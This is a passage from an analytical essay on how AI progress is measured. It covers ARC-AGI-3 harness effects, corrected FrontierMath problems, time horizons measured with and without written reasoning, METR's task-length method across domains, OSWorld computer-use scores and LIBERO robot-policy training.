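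The ARC-AGI scores come from a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but which pass through the developers' servers during a test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so more than one company has reached about this level. ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 at only one setting on ARC-AGI-3, so the model might be able to beat its score of 30.16%.

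The early ARC-AGI-3 scores are less comparable than they appear in the table. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The threefold rise from 0.50% to 1.5% could therefore be partly an effect of the prompt. The rise is small in percentage points, but a doubling time calculated from March to June would depend entirely on it.

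### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because one harness lets the model retain more information than the other.

In July, after looking into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, OpenAI had reported that the standard harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, avoids both losses.

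ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
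| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. In log-odds, going from 62.7% to 99.9% is a gain of 6.4, more than the 5.8 between the March and September records. This overstates the harness's effect a little, because log-odds magnify tiny differences near 100%. With "max" effort in both harnesses, the gain is 3.7, still nearly two-thirds of the six-month gain between records.

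In the standard harness, Astra also scored lower with low reasoning effort than with none, which is odd. This is possibly because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the standard harness preserves. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation, but it did find Astra's notes unusually precise, with an invented shorthand for positions, controls and unfinished plans. The standard harness may therefore test note-taking as much as reasoning, and some of Astra's improvement over earlier models may come from better note-taking.

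ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score is fair. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because a future general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. OpenAI argues that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and that customers use them that way. The human baseline supports OpenAI's argument, since the people who set it could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. Chollet has largely accepted this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He concedes "a potential parity issue" between companies but thinks clear reporting can handle it.

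For measuring a trend, keeping the harness fixed matters more than choosing the right one. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies this strictly. It treats an ARC-AGI-3 game without its images as a different environment, and compares agents only within the same environment. By that rule, the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is invalid, because the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW also published the comparison, but later noted this difference. The comparison in The Decoder's headline has a different flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden ones. The hidden games seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones in the standard harness.

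A better harness doesn't always raise a model's score. Before Astra, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness built with a few of the public games in mind. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

### The corrected mathematics problems

The Tier 4 series has a different fault, because its first and last scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

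The correction makes little difference at the start of the series, where the score is low with or without it. The best model at launch had solved two or three problems. If errors had made all 19 faulty problems impossible to get right, those two or three would be 6% to 10% of the 31 sound problems, instead of about 5% of the whole set.

The old scores are misleading in the middle of the series. On the same assumption, a perfect model could have scored no more than 62% on the old set. GPT-5.4 Pro's record of 38% represents 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, which would be about 60% of the sound problems. A chart of the published scores therefore makes progress look too slow up to June 2026 and too sudden afterwards. The distortion is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since models may still have earned the point on some of the flawed problems.

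*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier repair, in January 2026, when Epoch AI fixed a faulty problem statement and reran that problem only for models that had scored above 10%. Weaker models, most of them older, were not retested on it, which makes the trend slightly steeper.

Two of the 43 corrected problems are public and don't count towards the score, so each of the other 41 is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports 97.6% for Astra, which corresponds to 40 out of 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%.

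OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, so its models may have seen them before being tested. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved across two runs were also among those 20. With so few problems, these results can't rule out a small advantage, but they make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the earlier gains. Neither result covers Astra.

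### Training, spending and the harness

The largest jump in the ARC-AGI series came with reasoning training, as it did on the planning tasks. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), notes that ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o over four years. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. That version of o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so some of the jump came from practice with the format.

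More computation per question helped much less. With 172 times as much, o3 reached 87.5%, a gain of 11.8 points over more than seven doublings, or about 1.6 points per doubling. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes a similar pattern across models, with scores typically leveling off as thinking time grows.

On a harder test, spending can buy more. Knoop (2025), in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, lists three ARC-AGI-2 results from December 2025:

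- The winner of that year's competition, a small system built for the purpose, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20.
- A system from the company Poetiq scored 54% at $30.

Each step costs between 10 and 14 times as much as the one before and adds around 15 points. These are different systems, and the competition used its own hidden puzzles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending. Poetiq's result is also partly due to its harness, a loop in which the system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and tries again. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, identifies such loops as the common feature of the best entries that year.

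By September 2026 the link between effort and cost had partly reversed. In the standard harness, Astra's best run was also its cheapest, at about $475 for each of the 55 hidden games. A model that learns a game sooner probably needs fewer moves, and every move costs money. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game, still far less than Astra cost.

Higher spending explains little of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores over the summer. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's full run, which scored 7.8%, at close to $20,000. Astra's best run in the same harness cost about 30% more and scored eight times as high, so most of the gain must come from the model itself, whether from better reasoning or better notes. The adapter adds another 36 points without changing the model.

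### Reasoning without written steps

These scores don't show how much of the progress depends on models writing out their reasoning, which is usually called chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured this directly. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several partner groups tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and other fields. They used prompts and strict answer formats to keep the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

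The researchers then measured each question's length, meaning how much thinking it takes, in two ways. The first was the time a person needs to solve it with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had measured times for some questions and used another AI model's estimates for many of the rest. The second was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in a correct answer across eight attempts. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of question length and used it to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

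GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes of human work, or 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 when measured in human time (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and every 437 days when measured in tokens (341 to 571).

METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found in a study of software tasks that this length doubles every 182 days when models write out their reasoning. It therefore grows fourfold in a year, compared with roughly twofold without written reasoning. Ward and colleagues find that the two trends diverge after GPT-4 and conclude that most of the gain since then has come from written reasoning.

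The direction is plausible, but the factor of two is uncertain. The interval for the human-time trend includes 182 days, so the two rates might not differ on that measure. The tasks also differ. METR used long software jobs, while the Redwood study used mostly short questions, some of which test recall and need no steps. A model trained to reason in writing may also do badly when it has to answer at once, which would understate its ability to reason without writing. However, the doubling time changed little when the researchers used only questions with measured human times, so the AI-made estimates don't seem to explain the result.

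The three-minute figure is more informative about Tier 4 than the doubling times are. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, far beyond what GPT-5.5 could manage without writing out its steps. But GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model that could write out its steps and run code, solved more than a third of the old Tier 4.

Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none", but this is probably not a counterexample. A game lasts many moves, and the model can record what it has learned after each one, so it still works in written steps.

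### New tests start near zero

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, Astra came within one problem of a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored 3% on that benchmark's successor. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the successor, a set of 68 open conjectures from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem.

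AI progress can look nearly complete on old tests and barely begun on new ones because of how people build benchmarks. Designers choose tasks that current models fail, since a test that models already pass is of no use to them. ARC Prize aims for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and its stated goal is to measure whatever gap remains between the two. A new test therefore starts near 0% whatever the models can already do. Scores then rise along an S-curve as models improve, until the test saturates and the designers replace it. ARC Prize is already considering what should follow ARC-AGI-3, including tests of open-ended innovation.

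AI systems seem to be improving faster on each new ARC-AGI test. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years, the ARC-AGI-2 record rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, and the ARC-AGI-3 record rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because most of ARC-AGI-1's five years passed before any company had released a model with reasoning training, and that technique already existed when the later tests came out.

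A low score on a new test can also be a greater achievement than a high score on an old one. Every Tier 4 problem has a known answer, because a mathematician worked it out to write the question. The 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected were all still unsolved in August 2026, so Astra's 3% amounts to two new mathematical results.

Analysts need models that have taken both tests to link an old benchmark series to a new one, and Ho and colleagues use this method to merge benchmarks into a single capability score. The ARC-AGI results show that the link can depend heavily on which model is used. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks moderately harder than ARC-AGI-2 when Claude Opus 5 is the link, and much harder when GPT-5.6 Sol is. Part of the difference is probably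 due to a harness that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move.

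## Task length as a common measure: METR's comparison across domains

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, a software bug and an expense form can therefore all be expressed in minutes of human work, which lets METR compare two benchmarks without relying on models that have taken both.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which uses this unit. They fit an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures:

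log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where t is the time a person takes over the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the length of task that it completes half the time) and β is a slope. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by β. On METR's software tasks, β averages roughly 0.6.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the model should succeed 23% of the time. Other lengths work the same way:

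| Human time for the task | 12 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 8% |

A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Reaching it takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task's length, so the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. By the same arithmetic, the model with a one-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

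The hour in a one-hour horizon measures human labour, not how long a model can work alone, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limitations. The model usually finishes several times faster than a human.

The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of similar length, and results on individual tasks vary a lot. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5 as an example. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

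The horizon also depends on whose times are used. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times. Using the maintainers' times would give the same models much shorter horizons.

### The software series

The original suite had 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the shortest, a person takes three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, which takes eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR collected over 800 timed attempts by professionals, 2,529 hours in all. Each model tried each task about eight times.

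| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, before a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. All of them have wide margins of error. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve.

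Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together and doesn't change the slope of the line. They reported that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, moved the tests to different software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares its doubling times with those from the older suite, which by then had been used to test more models than the original paper covered.

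| Models released | Older suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is a weak test of the new suite, because METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other two rows, progress looks faster with the new tasks. The new suite lowered the horizon estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth between these two models rose from 26-fold to 61-fold.

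Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. The 89-day figure rests on two years of releases and came without a confidence interval. Some acceleration since 2024 is likely, because both suites show it and Kwa and colleagues had already found o3 above the long-run trend, but its size is much less certain.

METR found a mistake in its curve fitting soon afterwards, which it explains in a post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The fitting procedure penalised large values of β, a common way to keep estimates stable, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near or beyond the longest ones. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which inflated the horizon. METR removed the penalty in March 2026. A 20% cut in the horizon is about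 a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent rate, so the error had little effect on the trend.

The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. The suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR has human times for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too long, so horizons near the top of the scale are probably too high.

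Because so few tasks are longer than a model's horizon, its results on short tasks can move the horizon by hours. In one experiment, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

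METR therefore warns that its current suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon has no upper limit, but the length of the suite's longest task limits how much of it METR can measure. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in a February progress report.

Software tasks also mix planning with reasoning. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and by the reasoning model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's, and faulty reasoning for 6 and 7. These counts suggest that much of the gain came from recovering better from mistakes. They can't show that planning didn't improve, because o1 solved many tasks that GPT-4 couldn't, so the two models failed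 on different tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as scarce resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This suggests that models can have a shorter time horizon in one domain than in another and still improve at a similar rate in both.

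### Applying the measure to other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* asked whether other kinds of work show the same trend. METR didn't run a new set of tests. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and allowed some estimate of how long their tasks take people. The quality of those estimates varies widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the human times come from |
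|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | software and research | timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | engineers' estimates, collected by OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | mean of two experts' times |
| MATH | contest mathematics | the author, Thomas Kwa, timing himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | harder contest mathematics | a three-hour exam divided among 15 questions |
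| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | a rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes, by difficulty |
| OSWorld | using a desktop computer | length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | using websites | recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |

On some benchmarks, METR also increased the human completion times to account for failed attempts. The median OSWorld task takes a person 112 seconds, but people complete only 72% of the tasks. METR divides the time by the success rate to get 155 seconds, the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded.

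Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can distort the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. Kwa and colleagues raised this possibility for SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench annotators estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code, and may have set the times for easy repairs too low. That would widen the range of task times, so the same gain in ability would count as more doublings.

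METR also needed a slope, β, for each benchmark. Where it had scores for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, it fitted both the horizon, h, and β. Where it had only one overall percentage, it assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own software tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. For multiple-choice tests, it allowed for guessing. It then fitted a trend to the horizons of the record-setting models.

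METR left a benchmark out of the main comparison if most models had a slope (β) below 0.25. Below that value, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%, so length is only weakly related to difficulty.

### What the July 2025 study found

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, AI models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, which is useful evidence that the software trend isn't just a result of METR's choice of tasks.

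On the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so the best models were at about one to three minutes. These horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings, takes 22 months.

A likely cause was inaccurate clicking. METR cites OSWorld, which reports that more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The models had often written a correct and detailed plan, then clicked in the wrong place. This resembles the division between planning and control in a robot. Clicking errors are a weaker explanation for the WebArena results, because models there could read the structure of the page as text.

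The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, grew the slowest, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time.

For this series, METR used a different method based on disengagements, the points at which automated driving ends and the driver takes over. It took the mean distance between disengagements from a website that collects owners' reports and data from two apps, then converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements occur at a constant rate and T is the average time between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/T). This equals one half when t = T × ln 2, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of 42 minutes.

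This is the study's closest measure of embodied control, but the data cover only one company's product, on roads and in weather where owners chose to switch it on. They are too limited to show that control improves five times more slowly than reasoning. If owners use the system in harder conditions as it improves, the data understate its progress. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures.

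No domain in the study showed growth clearly slower than exponential. But METR notes that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on.

### How much the assumed slope matters

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes, and a model scores 50%. The tasks lie evenly around 8 minutes on a scale of doublings, so the horizon is 8 minutes whatever the slope. A year later, a new model scores 75%. If β is 0.6, a horizon of about 37 minutes produces that score:

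| Task | Doublings below the horizon | Log-odds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4.2 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 8 minutes | 2.2 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 32 minutes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 53% |
| Average | | | 75% |

If β is 1, the same score gives a horizon of about 26 minutes. With a steep slope, a model whose ability only slightly exceeds a task's difficulty is almost certain to complete it, so a given score implies a shorter horizon. The doubling time is 5.4 months with the first slope and 7.0 months with the second.

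The estimates differ more at higher scores. At a score of 90%, the horizon would be about 153 minutes with β = 0.6 and 68 minutes with β = 1. Both are longer than the benchmark's longest task, which takes 32 minutes.

METR checked the shortcut on benchmarks where it had results for single tasks. On its own suite, the horizons estimated from overall scores were usually within 25% of those estimated from single tasks, and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed 0.6, so the shortcut exaggerated the growth. For OSWorld, METR had only an overall score and an assumed slope, so that trend is one of the weaker ones in the study.

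### When longer doesn't mean harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is barely true of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes, and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. That is a slope of only about 0.15 per doubling of video length. Extending it would put the model's horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, but that figure would not measure the model's ability to do two days of work.

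METR considered whether long videos simply contain more irrelevant footage. It ran GPT-4o mini, a small model, on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a test that marks which parts of a video contain the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included zero. A question about a long video may still need only one or two facts, so the number of steps may stay the same as the footage gets longer.

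SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, listed with the fees clients paid. The success of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs also had no significant relation to the fee, even though a higher fee should mean more hours of work. METR couldn't explain this, given that the jobs resemble others on which length predicts success well.

A benchmark with human completion times can measure the time horizons of weaker models well but fail to measure those of stronger ones. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did hardly any worse on long questions than on short ones once their scores approached the top. METR omitted some of these results.

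The study reaches no conclusion about robot manipulation. Its appendix lists RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and uses the length of recorded demonstrations of 18 tasks as the human completion time, but the discussion of the results doesn't mention RLBench. METR listed it among the benchmarks that still needed scores for each task to show whether longer tasks are harder.

Without such scores, nobody can say whether a robot has a meaningful horizon. A person threads a needle in seconds and carries a box across a warehouse in minutes, but threading the needle is surely harder for a robot. If difficulty depends mostly on precision, touch or slippery objects, the slope could be as low as it is for videos. It might be higher for household jobs with many stages, where each extra minute adds another chance to fail.

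METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains catch up or stagnate. Later scores in computer use, the clearest example, provide some evidence.

### Computer use after the study

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as deleting a shop's cookies from the browser or repairing a spreadsheet. The model sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the state of the computer afterward. The best model in April 2024 completed 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people.

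The best systems scored a little over 40% in 2025, according to an Epoch AI essay on time horizons. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, cites a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The top system on that leaderboard scored 90.2%, but it may have used aids that the plain models lack.

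The two later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 version that fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news, so some of the rise from 40% to 83.5% may come from those fixes.

METR's method can roughly convert the scores into task lengths. If every OSWorld task takes the adjusted median of 155 seconds and the slope β is 0.6, the horizon rises from about 16 seconds in April 2024 to 17 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8, a factor of about 60 in 26 months. That is a doubling every four to five months, close to the rate METR reported for software and reasoning. However, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is much longer than most OSWorld tasks, so it depends heavily on the assumed slope.

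OSWorld 2.0 can test this because its tasks are much longer. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, to submit an expense claim, the model must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email inbox and charges in a bank account, recover personal details from an old report, and respond to a message that arrives halfway through.

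Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks. With a slope of β = 0.6 and a typical task length of 1.6 hours, this implies a horizon of about 20 minutes, close to the 17 minutes estimated from the short tasks. With β = 1, the estimates would be 38 minutes from these tasks and 8 minutes from the short ones. The two tests therefore agree best with a slope near 0.6, which gives METR's assumption some support for computer use.

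Human completion time is a weaker predictor of difficulty within OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of those that take over 163 minutes. Given its overall score of 18.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 should have completed nearly 40% of half-hour tasks and about 10% of three-hour tasks. The XLANG researchers observe that tasks people find easy often remain hard for the models. The agreement between 17 and 20 minutes is therefore partly luck.

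Even with that uncertainty, computer use doesn't seem to have caught up with software by June 2026. Software horizons had reached 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview. These are about 36 times and at least 48 times the computer-use horizon of about 20 minutes, near the lower end of the range METR found a year earlier. Horizons in both domains appear to have grown at about the same rate.

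In 2024 most failures involved bad clicks. In 2026, *OSWORLD 2.0* found that models handled single actions well but failed because they lost track of the whole task. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent under 7% of their effort on recovering from and fixing errors. Models can therefore have the same overall success rate on two tests for different reasons, such as poor control on one and losing track of a long task on the other.

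These estimates depend heavily on how the benchmark counts success. A task in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints. The 20.6% counts only tasks with every checkpoint met, as does the score Epoch AI charts. With credit for partly finished tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. Putting that figure into METR's formula would give a horizon of two hours, which is six times too long, because the formula applies to tasks scored as pass or fail.

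More computation mostly led to partial progress. GPT-5.5 generated about 37,000 tokens per task, finished 13.0% of the tasks and had a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 generated about 224,000 tokens per task, finished 20.6% and had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task, nearly three times as much as GPT-5.5.

Scores from September 2026 are far higher, partly because the measure changed. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. Steel.dev's leaderboard of company results lists Astra's figure as a partial score on the subset of tasks that run offline. The most comparable earlier figure is therefore 54.8% rather than 20.6%, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

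Steel.dev also lists a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic reported itself after changing some of the tasks and the grading. That score implies a horizon of about 65 minutes, three times that of Claude Opus 4.8 a few months before. If the gain is real, it would be the first good sign of computer use gaining on software, but part of it may come from an easier test.

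## Simulated robots: LIBERO, RLBench and BEHAVIOR

Most robot benchmarks run in simulators. A simulator can reset every object instantly, run many copies of a test in parallel and check the outcome automatically, all of which are slow or expensive with a physical robot.

LIBERO, which came out in 2023, is one of the most widely used. It has a single simulated arm that moves everyday objects. One trial runs as follows:

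1. The simulator loads a scene, such as a table with a bowl and a plate, in one of 50 stored starting arrangements.
2. The policy, which is the network that controls the robot, receives an instruction ("put the bowl on the plate"), camera images of the table and from the wrist, and usually the position of the arm.
3. The policy outputs a chunk, a short series of moves. Each move has seven numbers: three shift the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper.
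4. The simulator works out what the moves do to the objects and returns new images, and the policy outputs the next moves.
5. A program checks whether the goal condition holds, in this case whether the bowl is on the plate. If it holds before the step limit, the trial counts as a success.

Published LIBERO averages usually cover 40 tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where the objects are, Object varies which object to move, Goal varies what to do in one fixed scene, and Long contains tasks with several stages. With 50 trials per task, a full test has 2,000 trials.

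### How developers train a VLA for the test

A VLA starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text. Developers add a smaller network, called an action expert, that turns that model's internal features into movements. π0.5, a VLA that the American company Physical Intelligence published in April 2025, combines a language model of 2 billion parameters with an action expert of 300 million. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) note in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that many teams still build on π0.5.

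Developers first train the combined network on large collections of robot recordings, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. In a demonstration, a person steers the simulated arm through the task while the computer records the images and commands. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task.

Many VLAs learn from these recordings by flow matching. The training program takes a chunk of demonstrated actions, a, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

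x = t × ε + (1 − t) × a,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives x, t, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference ε − a. Suppose the operator moved the hand 4 cm, the noise is 10 and t is 0.5. The network receives 7 and should predict 6. Subtracting half of 6 from 7 recovers the 4 cm. When the VLA controls a robot, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps until a chunk of usable movements is left.

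This training makes the network's movements resemble the operator's, but it doesn't take into account whether the bowl ends up on the plate. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one VLA on RoboTwin, a simulator with two-armed robots. Two versions finished training with almost the same error, but one completed 85.5% of the trials and the other 83.8%.

Policies are normally trained on the same LIBERO tasks they are tested on, and the test changes little except the exact starting positions. A high score therefore shows that a policy can repeat those tasks with small variations. Developers of language models, by contrast, try to keep test questions out of the training data.

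### LIBERO reaches 97%

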